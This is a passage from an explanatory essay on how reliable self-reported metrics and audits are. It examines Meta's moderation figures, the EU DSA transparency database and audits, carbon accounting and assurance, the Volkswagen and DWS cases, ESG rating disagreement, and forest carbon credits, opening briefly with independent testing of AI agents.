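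Because testers write the prompts and record what the agent does, their results don't depend on what the company's filter logged. A pass can support the claim that a particular agent, in a particular configuration, resisted certain kinds of attack in a certain quarter. If the tests included requests about poisons, a pass would be far better evidence about the chatbot company's filter than a SOC 2 report. It would be weaker evidence about the next version of the model, or about attacks nobody had thought of. It would also provide little evidence about the underlying model, since a customer-service agent may refuse a request that the same model would answer in another product.

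Insurance gives the startup a reason to want demanding tests, because a certified agent that causes harm can lead to a claim. But it also writes the standard and benefits when more companies adopt it, which gives it a reason to want easier tests. Its claims record could eventually show which incentive is stronger, if insurers publish how often certified and uncertified agents cause losses.

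## Platform moderation figures at Meta and in the EU

Social media companies were publishing figures from their own safety records years before AI developers began to. Meta, then called Facebook, issued its first Community Standards Enforcement Report in May 2018. Since then, a former employee has leaked internal estimates that are very different from the published figures, an accounting firm has examined the figures, and a European law has required platforms to publish a record of each moderation decision. Readers can therefore compare Meta's figures with other evidence, which is seldom possible with figures for a chatbot's filter.

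### Two figures from moderation labels

When Meta acts on a post, for example by removing it or covering it with a warning, it labels the post with the rule the post broke. The company uses these labels to calculate a proactive rate, which is the share of the posts it acted on that it found before any user reported them. Meta's *Proactive rate* presents the figure as "an indicator of how effectively we detect violations", but warns that it leaves out violations the company failed to detect.

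Meta's other main figure is prevalence, the estimated share of views that showed violating content. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022) explains the method. Staff draw a sample of views from across Facebook or Instagram, and at least two reviewers judge each sampled post against the company's rules. A third reviewer settles any disagreement. If five in every 10,000 sampled views showed hate speech, prevalence is 0.05%. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta gives only an upper limit on prevalence.

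Suppose that users publish 100,000 hateful posts in a month. Classifiers find 4,850 of them, and user reports lead to another 150 removals. The proactive rate is 4,850 / 5,000, or 97%. Coverage is 5,000 / 100,000, or 5%. The proactive rate leaves out the 95,000 posts that nobody caught, so the same removals would give 97% whether users had published 5,000 hateful posts or a million.

The proactive rate can rise even while moderation gets worse. If the company hides its reporting button and user reports lead to only 50 removals, the proactive rate rises to 99% and coverage drops to 4.9%. Gizmodo, relaying the Wall Street Journal, reports that some Facebook employees claimed something similar had happened. They said the company had cut the time reviewers spent on hate-speech complaints and reduced the number of complaints, which made its automated moderation look more successful. The European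 Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) gives the preliminary view that Meta did not provide a simple enough way for users to report illegal content. The Commission was concerned with users' rights, but a clumsy reporting system would also raise the proactive rate.

### The Haugen documents

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a data scientist who had left Facebook that May, disclosed tens of thousands of internal documents. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* quotes the complaints her lawyers filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. One internal study estimated that Facebook acted on about 2% of hate speech, and that exceeding 10–20% would be very hard in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy. Another document gave "an optimistic estimate" that Facebook deleted less than 5% of all hate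 speech posted. According to Gizmodo, a research team at the company had estimated that automated systems were removing posts responsible for 3–5% of hate-speech views.

The public figures were far higher. In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Guy Rosen (2021), then Facebook's vice president of integrity, gave a proactive rate of over 97% for hate speech, up from 23.6% when the company first published one. A Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress the year before that the company removed 94% of the hate speech it found. Zuckerberg was probably describing the proactive rate, and a listener could easily have missed the words "it found".

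Both sets of figures can be right, as they are in the example. The internal estimates also came from company staff, and they count different things (actions, deletions and views). But all of them are below 10%, and the researchers had no obvious reason to make their employer look bad. Anyone who read 97% as the share of hate speech that Facebook removed probably overestimated that share by a factor of about twenty.

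### Is prevalence a better measure?

Rosen agreed that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and argued that critics should look at prevalence instead. Hate speech made up about 0.05% of views, almost half the level of three quarters earlier. Besides removing posts, Facebook also showed doubtful ones to fewer people. Facebook (2019) had already argued that a post does harm by being seen, and that some posts reach vastly more people than others. Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) reported that an outside advisory group had found the company's metrics reasonable.

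Prevalence answers one of the criticisms well because staff sample from everything people view, including posts that neither a classifier nor a user flagged. A company that removes only 5% of hateful posts could still protect most users if the other 95% had hardly any readers. Prevalence is much better evidence than the proactive rate for the claim that people seldom see hate speech on Facebook.

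The prevalence figure is weaker evidence that Facebook's moderation works, because prevalence also depends on how much hate speech people post and what else they look at. If people viewed the same amount of hate speech but twice as much harmless content, prevalence would fall by almost half. A platform with no moderators might also have a prevalence of 0.05% if its users posted little hate speech. Rosen credited better AI systems with a significant part of the fall, which is plausible. The company could test this by withholding a new classifier from a random group of users for a few weeks and comparing how much hate speech they and other users saw.

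A global average can also hide a serious problem in one country. Suppose a country accounts for 1% of Facebook's views and one view in a hundred there shows hate speech, twenty times the average. That country would add only 0.01 percentage points to the global figure. The documents quoted by CBS News suggest that such gaps existed. Facebook lacked Hindi and Bengali classifiers, so it never flagged much of the anti-Muslim content in those languages, and its rate of action on hate speech in Afghanistan was "worryingly low", according to one study. The sampling doesn't cover every language or every part of the apps, though Meta says the parts it covers account for more than 90% of views.

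Meta also decides what counts as hate speech. It writes the rules, trains the reviewers and checks their work. Agreement between two reviewers shows that they apply the rules consistently, but the people a post insults might still disagree with both of them. As with the poison filter's labels, a narrower definition would lower the figure without changing what users see. Any company has to choose a definition, so this isn't a reason to dismiss the figure. But outsiders could label the same sample under a fixed definition, and Meta could publish both results.

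### What EY examined

Rosen also pointed out that Facebook had volunteered for an independent audit of its metrics. The accounting firm EY examined two assertions by Meta's management under the AICPA's attestation standards. The examination gave reasonable assurance, and EY signed its opinion on 6 May 2022.

The first assertion was that Meta had effective controls over the preparation of the enforcement report as of 31 December 2021. The criteria came from a general internal control framework by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission. The second assertion was that Meta had correctly calculated the metrics for the last quarter of 2021, and the criteria were the company's own definitions. EY concluded that both assertions were fairly stated in all material respects.

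The examined figures for hate speech on Facebook were 17.4 million pieces of content acted on, a proactive rate of 95.9% and a prevalence of 0.02% to 0.03%. The proactive rate was slightly worse than the one Rosen had given a few months earlier, while prevalence had roughly halved. A reader who relied on the proactive rate would have thought things were getting worse.

EY states in its letter that it gives no "opinion or any other form of assurance" on Meta's policies, or on how Meta identified, labelled and acted on violating content, although all the metrics depend on that work. In the example, an examiner working within the same limits would confirm the 97% without checking whether the 5,000 posts were hateful or looking for the other 95,000.

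The opinion still has some value, because Haugen's documents had led people to suspect that the company misrepresented its numbers, and EY's work makes simple miscounting or invention less likely. But it provides almost no evidence that moderation was effective, because EY could have reached the same conclusion whether Facebook was removing 5% of hate speech or 95%. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) reported that EY had found the calculations fairly stated and the controls well designed and "operating effectively", but that passage doesn't mention the exclusion of labelling.

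### What Meta publishes now

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still covers prevalence, content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts, although the hate speech category is now called "hateful conduct". In 2022 the proactive rate counted content that Meta had "found and flagged" before a user reported it, but it now counts content "found and actioned" before a report. Under the new wording, a post that a classifier flags on Monday, a user reports on Tuesday and a reviewer removes on Wednesday no longer counts as proactive. According to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*, the company published both the old and new versions of the rate for the second half of 2022, so readers can see how much of any change came from the method.

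Meta has also begun to describe its moderation mistakes. Meta's *Precision* defines precision as the estimated share of its actions taken against content that broke the rules, and its *False Positive Volume* defines that measure as the estimated number of wrongful removals. Social Media Today quotes precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. These figures are useful to people whose posts Meta wrongly removes, but they don't count the violations Meta misses.

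The interest in wrongful removals is consistent with a policy change Meta made in January 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes steps to "allow for more speech", including waiting for user reports before acting on less severe violations. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta then acted on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content on Facebook, its lowest figure since 2018 and about a fifth of the number in EY's examination. Meta reported that prevalence was largely unchanged for most problem areas.

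If removals can fall sharply while prevalence hardly changes, the earlier removals may have done little to reduce how much violating content people saw, or reviewers may now be counting fewer posts as violations. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but an outside team could find out by using a fixed definition of a violation.

### The EU's database of moderation decisions

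The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a platform that restricts a post or an account to give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must also send a copy to a public database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. Each record gives the ground for the decision, the type of violation, the dates and whether the platform used automation. *Automated Transparency* (2024) called the database revolutionary, because earlier transparency reports gave only totals for periods of six months or more.

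However, the platforms fill in the labels themselves. As *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) notes, the database also leaves out the moderated content, so nobody can check a record marked "nudity" against the picture. Researchers have instead compared the records with the platforms' own transparency reports.

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci did this in *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) for all 353 million records that eight large social networks submitted in the first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, had the most inconsistencies. X's transparency report listed about two million actions over 54 days and attributed 74% of those against accounts to automation, but X sent the database only 466,000 records in 100 days and marked every one as involving no automation. It also dated every decision to the day the content appeared, which seems very unlikely for human moderators working without automated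 help.

Facebook's and TikTok's figures were also inconsistent. Facebook reported that automation had removed 46.7 million pieces of content, 94% of its removals, but it marked none of its database records as fully automated. Meta may have counted decisions as partly automated because people check the systems' accuracy afterwards, but Trujillo and colleagues consider and reject this interpretation. TikTok attributed 45% of its removals to automation in its report and 95% in the database. The reports and the database covered only partly overlapping periods, which could explain some of these differences but hardly X's.

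*From Reports to Reality* (Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn, 2025) compared the Instagram account closures in Meta's transparency reports with those in the database over several reporting periods. Meta's second report listed 15.4 million closures and the database 9.0 million. The third report listed 18.0 million and the database 12.6 million. In the fourth period the database had the higher figure, with 23.7 million closures against 18.5 million in the report. A steady undercount in the database can't explain this reversal. Terminology may explain some of the mismatch, since Meta's reports count "account terminations" and the database records "account restrictions".

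The Commission then introduced common templates for transparency reports, starting with data from July 2025. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) repeated the comparison for the second half of 2025, using 630 million records. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their own rules, and its two columns should match.

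| Platform | Actions in the EU database | Actions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, without ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
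| X | none | 20.9 million |

Part of Snapchat's gap may come from mislabelling. It marked 1.76 million database records as responses to notices of illegal content, but reported only 2,961 such actions. Even if all of those records belonged in the table, more than 17 million actions would still be missing.

A large mismatch between the two sources is good evidence that at least one is wrong or that they count different things, but a close match is much weaker evidence that both are right. Facebook's two figures differ by only 7%, but Meta's systems produced both, and they would agree just as well if Meta had missed most violations. Like the poison filter's log, the database contains only the cases that somebody acted on.

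The new templates include recall, the share of violating content that an automated system catches, which could help with this. Meta reported recall of 52% for Facebook and 73% for Instagram, and accuracy of 100% for both. These figures are compatible because nearly all content follows the rules. If one post in 10,000 breaks them, a system that misses half of those posts and makes no other mistakes is 99.995% accurate.

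Recall is close to coverage, and 52% is a far less misleading figure than 97%. But the 52% combines all types of violation, so it doesn't show that Facebook now catches ten times as much hate speech as in the leaked estimates. Recall also depends on how a platform estimates what it missed. YouTube reported recall of 0.15% for users' content and 99.96% for ads, which suggests that recall doesn't yet measure the same thing everywhere.

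### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The largest platforms must also pay for an annual independent audit of their compliance with the Act. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, studied the first round, which covered 19 services. EY, Deloitte and KPMG did most of the audits.

Auditors can see internal data, and in some cases they found problems that outside researchers could not have discovered from the database. When Deloitte applied Zalando's own methods to the online fashion shop's internal data, it got different numbers from those in Zalando's transparency report. At Booking.com, Deloitte found wrong totals for orders from national authorities. It could not reach a conclusion about LinkedIn's main transparency report because LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems and processes behind it.

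Most auditors nevertheless relied heavily on the platforms' own documents, and few systematically compared the transparency reports with the database. X's auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had complied with its duty to send its decisions to the database, although X's submissions included those implausible early records. The duty is to submit records without undue delay, so the auditor may not have considered whether the labels made sense. Some audit reports also revealed that the platforms had set their own benchmarks for compliance, and DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists this among the reports' more useful disclosures.

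The audits were least informative about the duties the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no verdict on 14 duties each for Facebook and Instagram, including the database duty, because of those investigations. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) found four similar refusals to give an opinion on the duties to assess and reduce risks to society.

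These gaps also affect the totals. Facebook fully met 47 duties, which is 90% of those that received a verdict but only 71% of those that applied. It partly met another five. Meta (2024) publicised a figure of over 90%.

Auditors published their second round of reports in late 2025. KPMG (2026), one of the auditors, calculated that positive opinions on individual duties had risen from 72% to 79% and negative ones had fallen from 11% to 6%. Compact (2026) counted negative overall opinions for 19 of the 23 services in scope. The two results are compatible because a single negative finding makes the overall opinion negative. Google stresses this rule in its summary, since EY found that its five services had complied with 331 of 352 duties.

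A count of duties gives each one the same weight, so keeping the documents behind a risk assessment counts as much as reducing the risk. Document keeping is also much easier to audit.

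## Sustainability reports and carbon credits

Platforms mostly publish counts of what their staff or software did, but companies' sustainability reports contain many figures that nobody counted or measured, because no instrument could. These reports describe a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, which covers anything from greenhouse gases to injuries and the make-up of the board. Investors use the figures to choose shares, and accounting firms check them for a fee.

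### How a company arrives at a carbon figure

Suppose the chatbot company wants to publish its greenhouse gas emissions for a year. Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules that divides emissions into three "scopes". Scope 1 covers emissions from fuel the company burns, Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers emissions from suppliers making what it buys and customers using what it sells.

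The company uses twelve buildings. Electricity bills for ten of them add up to 45,000 megawatt-hours. The landlords of the other two don't pass on their bills, so an analyst estimates 5,000 megawatt-hours from the floor area. The analyst then multiplies the total by the local grid's average emission factor, 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, and gets 20,000 tonnes. The company has also bought certificates from wind farms for 40,000 megawatt-hours. Under the Protocol, it must report a second, "market-based" figure that counts that electricity as zero, which comes to 4,000 tonnes. Both figures follow the rules, and the company will probably quote the lower one in its press release.

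The company also spent $200 million on servers, and it has no meter in the factories that made them. The analyst multiplies the spending by a published average of 0.5 kilograms per dollar and gets 100,000 tonnes, five times the higher electricity figure. The company's reported emissions would rise by 10,000 tonnes if it bought the same machines next year at 10% higher prices, but they wouldn't change if it switched to a supplier with much cleaner factories and the same prices.

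Carmakers have to estimate on a far larger scale, because most of their Scope 3 emissions come from fuel that customers will burn in later years. A catalogue entry for the *Volkswagen AG 2014 Sustainability Report* gives Scope 3 emissions of 328,881,475 tonnes. Volkswagen's *Sustainability 2014 at a Glance* (2015), a summary brochure, reports sales of 10.14 million vehicles that year and average emissions of 126 to 168 grams of CO2 per kilometre, depending on the region. At 150 grams, those vehicles would emit about 228 million tonnes if each were driven 150,000 kilometres and 304 million if each were driven 200,000. Both distances are reasonable assumptions, but the resulting estimates differ by 76 million tonnes, whereas Volkswagen published its Scope 3 figure to the nearest tonne.

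### What the assurer checks

Until now, assurers have mostly worked under ISAE 3000, which covers almost any subject. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which wrote that standard, has since written ISSA 5000 for sustainability alone. The new standard applies to reporting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 FAQ Relevant to European Union* (2025) describes it as "framework neutral", meaning an assurer can use it with any suitable reporting criteria, including the EU's. It doesn't prescribe what companies must report.

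ISSA 5000 covers both limited and reasonable assurance. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) equates reasonable assurance with the level reached in an audit of a company's accounts, and limited assurance with the lighter "review" that some companies get instead. The two levels differ from the planning stage onwards. For limited assurance, the practitioner considers which disclosures are likely to contain a material error. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must also consider what kind of error each disclosure might contain, such as a missing building, a wrong amount or a bill from the wrong year, and design tests for it.

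Applied to the chatbot company's carbon figure, the work might look like this:

| Part of the figure | Limited assurance | Reasonable assurance adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ten buildings with bills | Ask who collects the bills, and compare the total with last year's | Trace a sample of entries to the bills, and look for buildings missing from the list |
| Two estimated buildings | Ask how the analyst made the estimate, and judge whether the method is suitable | Make a separate estimate, or compare the analyst's with a later meter reading |
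| Servers | Check that the factor comes from a recognised source | Trace the spending to the accounts, and test whether the factor suits this kind of server |

The extra work adds a lot of confidence in the electricity figure. It adds much less in the server figure, which would still rest on an industry average even if the assurer traced every invoice. If the reporting rules allow spending-based estimates, a correctly calculated one isn't a misstatement, just as the poison filter's 99% wasn't.

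### The EU stays with limited assurance

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022 made assurance compulsory for large companies. It required limited assurance at first and allowed for a later move to reasonable assurance. In 2025 the European Commission proposed cutting back the law in its Omnibus package. The CSSF's *Omnibus package*, a page from Luxembourg's financial regulator, notes that the proposal removed the Commission's option to move to reasonable assurance. The final text kept that change, and the law firm Arthur Cox confirms that assurance will remain limited.

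Linklaters' *EU Omnibus I Directive published in the Official Journal of the EU* (2026) reports that the new directive entered into force on 18 March 2026 and that member states have until 19 March 2027 to put the reporting changes into national law. The CSRD now applies only to companies with more than 1,000 employees and, according to Particle News, more than €450 million in turnover, so most of the companies the original law would have covered are now exempt. According to Accountancy Europe's *Omnibus explained CSRD factsheet* (2026), the Commission has until 1 July 2027 to adopt a limited assurance standard. The first companies reported in 2025 on their 2024 data, so some will have published two or three assured reports before the EU adopts the standard for assuring them.

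Supporters of the lighter requirement can point to the cost, which falls on companies still building the systems to collect the data. They can also argue that tests designed for financial accounts don't suit figures like the one for servers, and that a positive opinion would make estimates seem more reliable than they are. The IAASB holds that limited assurance, while weaker, "will still enhance stakeholders' confidence".

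Kraten (2019), in *Sustainability Reports and the Limitations of ‘Limited’ Assurance*, doubts that limited assurance adds much confidence. Kraten, an accounting professor, read the assurance letters in the 2018 sustainability reports of Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler. PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) listed eight procedures for Volkswagen but described only one specifically. Deloitte listed seven for Fiat Chrysler, and the two lists differed. Both firms concluded only that nothing had come to their attention, which Kraten thinks someone could say without having looked for problems. PwC added that outsiders should not base decisions on its letter, although the letter appeared in a report written for outsiders.

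Kraten's ostrich comparison is unfair, because a practitioner has to do some real work to reach even a negative conclusion. Kraten's comparison with an agreed-upon procedures letter is a better argument. In that kind of letter, an accountant lists each test and its result but gives no overall conclusion, and readers can judge how likely the accountant was to find a problem. Readers of a limited assurance letter need the same information, but letters written under the new standard may not include it. IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) provides model letters for practitioners to adapt, but it shows only the possible position, structure and general content of the summary of work in a limited assurance letter.

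A company can already buy reasonable assurance for its metered electricity and limited assurance for the rest, which seems more sensible than using one level for everything. The Omnibus doesn't forbid this split, but it removes the reason to start fixing records now for companies that had expected to need reasonable assurance in a few years.

### Volkswagen's assured report

Volkswagen (2015) announced its 2014 sustainability report on 4 May 2015. The catalogue entry lists an independent limited assurance report among its contents. The Huffington Post's *Here’s The Joke Of A Sustainability Report That VW Put Out* and TriplePundit (2015) both name PwC as the firm that provided the assurance. On 18 September, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of installing software that cheated emissions tests. The violations covered model years 2009 to 2015, so the assurance was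 given during the fraud but before the scandal.

The software detected laboratory tests and turned up the car's pollution controls during them. According to *Where Were the Auditors and Attorneys during the Sustainability Charade?*, an article in The CPA Journal, monitoring had found that the cars produced up to 35 times as much pollution on the open road as in a government laboratory.

An assurer of a sustainability report compares what the company discloses with reporting criteria. PwC gave limited assurance under ISAE 3000 that the disclosures in Volkswagen's 2017 nonfinancial report complied with German law and the principles of the Global Reporting Initiative, a widely used set of reporting standards (Volkswagen, 2018). The procedures that Kraten lists from the following year's letter are similar. They include learning how the company is organised, asking how staff prepared the report,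 and comparing selected disclosures. None of them involves measuring a car's exhaust while it is being driven. Kraten suggests that PwC's one specific procedure, a check on how Volkswagen added up its Scope 3 emissions, may have been a response to the scandal. But Scope 3 covers greenhouse gases, and the software concealed nitrogen oxides, which are an air pollutant outside Scope 3, so even a flawless check of the carbon figures would have missed the concealment.

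Reasonable assurance would probably have missed the deception too. An assurer who wanted better evidence about exhaust gases would have turned to the official test certificates. These were genuine and came from outside the company, but the software had been written to obtain them. The regulators found out because someone measured the cars' emissions in a place where the software didn't detect a test.

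The ranking agencies did no better. That same September, the Dow Jones Sustainability Index named Volkswagen the leader of the car industry. Linda Greer, a scientist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, complained in *Volkswagen takes down corporate social responsibility in its plunge to the bottom* that such rankings award points for more than a hundred items, many of them trivial, and rely heavily on what companies report about themselves. Basic compliance with air pollution rules either earns no points or is lost among the other items. Greer accepts that no ranking could be expected to catch a sophisticated fraud. That is fair, but a ranking that left out compliance was unlikely to catch even a crude one.

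### DWS and the ESG Engine

Volkswagen lied to regulators. DWS, a German fund manager majority-owned by Deutsche Bank, got into trouble for the more ordinary failure of not enforcing a policy it had published.

DWS had built a tool called the ESG Engine, which combined data from several vendors and graded thousands of companies from A to F on matters such as carbon risk and controversial business conduct. From January 2019, the website of its American subsidiary carried a policy requiring research analysts to consider material ESG factors in their valuations and recommendations. In December 2019, the subsidiary paid an investment magazine to publish an interview headlined "When ESG is in your DNA", in which one of its senior leaders said of the Engine, "Every DWS investment team uses it to make investment decisions for their portfolio."

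*In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how this happened. The subsidiary's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most" before publication, but the change never reached the printed version and nobody noticed. The subsidiary had no formal process for confirming that anyone had consulted the Engine before making an investment. Some senior portfolio managers had never heard of the policy or weren't sure it applied to them. For a time, the team responsible for ESG integration consisted of one employee in Frankfurt, who made occasional, undocumented checks.

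In late 2020 a larger team finally took a sample of the year's research notes. About 54% of the notes on shares and 21% of the notes on bonds mentioned ESG criteria. DWS therefore had evidence from its own records that its public statements were doubtful. It left the policy and the interview online and didn't revise its answers to prospective clients.

The two percentages measure what analysts wrote down. An analyst could have considered a company's pollution without mentioning it, or mentioned it in a stock phrase without considering it. DWS's *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* relies on this difference when it stresses that the SEC did not find that staff had failed to consider ESG factors, only that the company lacked procedures to document this consistently. That is a correct reading of the order but a weak defence of the advertising, because management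 had been telling clients that analysts were following the policy when, according to the SEC, it "could not actually know" whether they were.

In September 2021 DWS added a compulsory ESG section to its template for research notes. This may well have made analysts think about ESG more often, but it also made the 2020 test useless for later notes, since practically all of them will mention ESG whether or not the analyst considered it. To find out whether analysts do consider it, DWS would have to look at something the template doesn't require, such as how often an analyst changes a valuation after reading a bad grade from the Engine.

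The American subsidiary paid $19 million without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) also covers a $6 million penalty for an unrelated failure to guard against money laundering, so the $25 million total often given in accounts of the case overstates the ESG penalty. The SEC did not need to show an intent to deceive, because negligence is enough under the provisions it used.

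The German case took longer. In May 2022, about 50 officials searched the offices of DWS and Deutsche Bank after a former DWS manager made allegations, which Fortune (2022) describes. DWS's chief executive resigned. Prosecutors said at the time that there were indications DWS had considered ESG factors in only a minority of investments, contrary to its funds' prospectuses. The case they closed in 2025 was narrower. IPE, a magazine for pension investors, reports that DWS was fined €25 million for advertising between mid-2020 and January 2023 in which it called itself a "leader" in ESG and described ESG as "an integral part of our DNA". The prosecutors found that these statements did not match reality, since the company was still partway through its transformation. Terra Daily quotes their general rule: "Statements in external relations must not go beyond what can actually be implemented."

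DWS accepted the fine, which it said was for a negligent administrative offence, and conceded that its marketing had sometimes been "exuberant". Authorities in both countries penalised the company for claiming more than its controls could support, and neither authority's final decision established how green the portfolios were.

### Six raters and one company

Even if every analyst had consulted the Engine, its grades would have depended on which vendors supplied the data. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings that six agencies gave the same 924 companies. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. Moody's and Standard & Poor's credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, have a correlation of 0.92.

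Two rating agencies can disagree for three reasons. They may differ in scope, when one rates something the other ignores, such as lobbying. They may differ in weight, when they give the same item different importance. Or they may differ in measurement, when they rate the same item from different data. For instance, one agency may judge how a company treats its workers by staff turnover, and another by the number of labour lawsuits against it. To separate these causes, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and reconstructed each agency's ratings from them. Measurement explained 56% of the disagreement, scope 38% and weight 6%.

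This weakens the common defence that raters simply have different values. Differences in values would show up mainly in scope and weight, and readers could allow for them by choosing a rater whose priorities they share. It is harder to allow for two agencies reaching opposite conclusions about the same company's labour practices. Some of the measurement gap may still be legitimate, since turnover and lawsuits are both relevant to how workers fare. But the paper also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that gave a company good marks in one category tended to give it good marks in the others. That would happen if analysts let their general impression of a company influence their scores in each category, or if the agency's method rewarded the same habits, such as publishing many policies, in every category.

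When ratings disagree this much, companies can also choose a favorable one to advertise. If six agencies' ratings were normally distributed and every pair had a correlation of 0.54, about half of all companies would be in the top fifth of at least one agency's list. All of them could truthfully say they were "rated in the top 20% for sustainability", so a reader should treat that claim like the one published pass out of five tests.

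### Carbon credits and the forest that might have been

A carbon credit stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project kept out of the atmosphere or removed from it. Companies buy credits to offset their own emissions, and some then call a product or a whole business "carbon neutral". Many credits come from projects that protect tropical forest. The developer predicts how much forest would disappear without the project, which is the baseline, and later measures how much did disappear:

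credits = predicted loss − observed loss

Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares without its project, and the forest loses 600 with it. The project gets credit for the other 400 hectares. If clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the project earns 160,000 credits, at one per tonne, before registries make deductions for fires and for logging that moves nearby. Researchers then estimate, from losses in similar forest elsewhere, that this forest would have lost 650 hectares without the project. By that estimate, the project saved 50 hectares, or 20,000 tonnes, and seven in every eight credits represent no avoided emissions.

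The prediction was about 54% too high, but the developer received eight times as many credits as it should have, because credits are the difference between two large numbers and a moderate error in either can cause a much larger percentage error in the result. The researchers' estimate is sensitive in the same way. If their figure of 650 hectares could be wrong by 10% either way, the project might have saved 115 hectares, or it might have lost 15 more than it would have without protection. The researchers therefore can't say precisely how well the project did, but even 115 hectares is less than a third of what the developer received credit for.

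The developer hires and pays an outside verifier to check the figures before a registry issues the credits. The verifier can confirm the 600 hectares quite well with satellite images and a few site visits, but can't observe how much forest would have been lost without the project. For that prediction, the verifier can only check that the developer used an approved method. The older methods gave developers wide discretion, including the choice of a "reference region" whose past deforestation set the rate. A developer who picked a region beside a new highway could get a high baseline without breaking any rule.

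West, Wunder, Sills and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation*, tested 26 projects in six countries on three continents. For each project, they used a computer to build a weighted mixture of unprotected forest areas that resembled the project area and its deforestation before the project began. They then compared deforestation in the two after the project began. In this method, called a synthetic control, the forest loss in the mixture corresponds to the 650 hectares. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For 18 of the 26 projects, the developers had published enough to compare expected credits with results. They had expected 89 million credits by 2020, but West and colleagues could support 5.4 million, about 6%. Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to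 offset their own emissions.

Probst, Toetzke, Kontoleon and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, looked beyond forests. They combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, which had received about a fifth of all credits ever issued, and used 51 studies of similar measures carried out without credits as a further check. They estimated that less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions, with large differences between types of project:

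| Type of project | Share of credits with a real reduction behind them |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, a gas used in electrical equipment | 16% |
| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% |
| Wind power | No significant reduction |
| Improved management of existing forests | No significant reduction |

The top and bottom results in the table are easy to explain. A factory has hardly any reason to destroy HFC-23 unless someone pays for it or the law requires it, so it's fairly safe to predict that the factory would otherwise have released the gas. A wind farm sells electricity, and investors might well have built it without the credits. The forest result is higher than the 6% in West and colleagues because it draws on several studies with different projects and methods. It isn't fully independent of their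 work, since West and Andreas Kontoleon helped write both papers.

Verra, the American non-profit whose registry issues most forest credits, rejected the findings in 2023. It argued that synthetic controls overlook local causes of deforestation, so the comparison areas did not represent what the project areas faced. It also considered the worldwide satellite data behind the comparison too crude. Mitchard and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, made similar criticisms in more detail and added that mistakes in the calculations biased the results against the projects.

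The objection about satellite data has some force. If the images missed half of all clearing everywhere, the matched forest in the example would seem to have lost 325 hectares and the project 300. The project would then get credit for saving 25 hectares when it had saved 50. But doubling the measured effect would still leave it far below 400 hectares. The objection about local causes is harder to dismiss for a single project, because developers may choose forest that faces a new threat, which its past deforestation wouldn't show. They may also choose remote forest that faces hardly any threat, because it is cheap to protect. For local causes to explain the overall result, the comparison areas would have to be too safe in project after project. Verra also has an interest in the answer, since it earns a fee on the credits it issues.

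Verra was already replacing the rules that the studies had tested. In November 2023 it published a new method, VM0048, under which developers no longer choose their own reference region. Instead, Verra obtains deforestation data for a whole country or province, calculates the expected loss, and divides it among the forests there using a map of where clearing is most likely. If Verra assigned 700 hectares of expected loss to the forest in the example, the project would get credit for 100 hectares instead of 400. A year later the Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market, an independent body that sets quality rules for credits, approved the method for its quality label. Credits that Verra had issued under the old methods remained on the market.

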